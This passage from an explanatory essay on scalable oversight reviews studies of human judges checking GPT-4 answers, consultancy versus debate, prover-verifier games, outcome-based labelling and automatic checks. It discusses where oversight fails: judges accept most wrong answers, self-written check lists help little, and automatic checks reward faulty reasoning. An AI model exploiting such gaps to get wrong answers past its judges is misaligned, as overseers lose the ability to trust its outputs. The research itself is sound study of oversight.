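Total accuracy is the wrong measure for training, because a judge who always accepts the model's answer scores 75% but approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, which teaches the model nothing. Participants rejected 72 of the 192 wrong guesses, so they accepted up to 62% of them. The overall score implies that they accepted about 82% of the correct ones. Their verdicts carried some information about correctness, even though they scored below the model. But in 20 of the 72 cases, the model had changed its answer during the conversation. In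 about 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions, which would be harder to do with a model that answered consistently.

Participants in the second study had much more time. The 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. All first saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check it.

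| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's list of questions to check | 73% |
| Online research alone (10 people, not randomly assigned) | 73% |
| Always accepting GPT-4's answer | 75% |

The lists didn't help. Among the first 67 people, those who received them did slightly worse (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in a second wave, where people earned $15 for each correct answer. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert to useful information. Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, though two others scored 50% and 58%.

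People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who confirms three minor claims in a wrong answer may come to trust its conclusion too. This explanation is plausible, but all the randomised groups saw the answer before they did their research, so the study can't distinguish the effect of confirmation bias from that of misleading sources. A fair test would randomly hide the answer from some people until they had finished their research.

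These results are compatible with the ones on debate, because the lists came from the model that had given the answer, and nothing rewarded it for exposing its own mistake. Recchia and colleagues know of no public evidence that any protocol beats open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant. The consultancy in Carro and colleagues' study is an easier baseline to beat, because the consultant defended both the true and the false statement on each topic.

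### Answers that are easier to check, and consequences shown first

Developers can also train the system to write answers that a weaker judge can verify. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) do this in prover-verifier games, repeatedly training a model to write solutions that a small verifier model can evaluate. The aim is to make the reasoning easy to follow, which is different from ensuring that the conclusion is true. A clear layout alone is not enough, as Kenton and colleagues found when they made the solver set out its work in short numbered steps, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly, perhaps because the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

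Another option is to have the judge label an answer only after seeing what it leads to. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues is the clearest evidence that this can improve binary labels. The value of purchases fell during training when simulated customers gave their labels immediately, and rose when they learned the outcome first.

The simulation worked because a table recorded what each product could do. If a language model had to imagine the consequences of medical advice, and shared the false belief behind that advice, it would describe the patient recovering. Simulated outcomes have to reveal a large share of the errors for the same reason that critics do, and the threshold would again be two-thirds for the hypothetical raters who overrate polish. Simulation would not change the labels where outcomes take years to appear or nobody has modelled them.

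### When a check replaces the judge

There is little reason to ask a judge whether an answer is right if software can check it. Kenton and colleagues studied mathematics because they could measure success there, and they say that anyone with known correct answers for a real task would simply train on them. Software can also check code that has tests and puzzles with one solution, such as the ARC-AGI-2 grids. Judges are still needed for tasks that software can't check in this way, such as summarising a long report, doing open-ended research or weighing one person's interests against another's.

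Some checks, such as looking up a quotation, still need a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 10% and 5%, a false claim survives one check at most 15% of the time and three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time. If all three checks miss the same false claims, they catch no more than one check would.

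Automatic checks also miss things, because someone has to decide in advance what they will cover. Elasky and colleagues used a version of their programming benchmark with newly generated tests because the original tests had passed some wrong programs and failed some correct ones. In the mathematics experiment, the check compared only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could get full reward. That may be fine for someone who needs the number, but not for a student who wants to learn the method. The solver's reward on its training problems also exceeded its reward on new problems by more with the automatic check than with the AI judge, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why.

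For the Python question, only a developer who has thought about order would test an unsorted list. Even that test leaves out lists that contain other lists, which make both answers raise an error. If the user's data include such lists, answer 2 passes the test but still doesn't do what they wanted.
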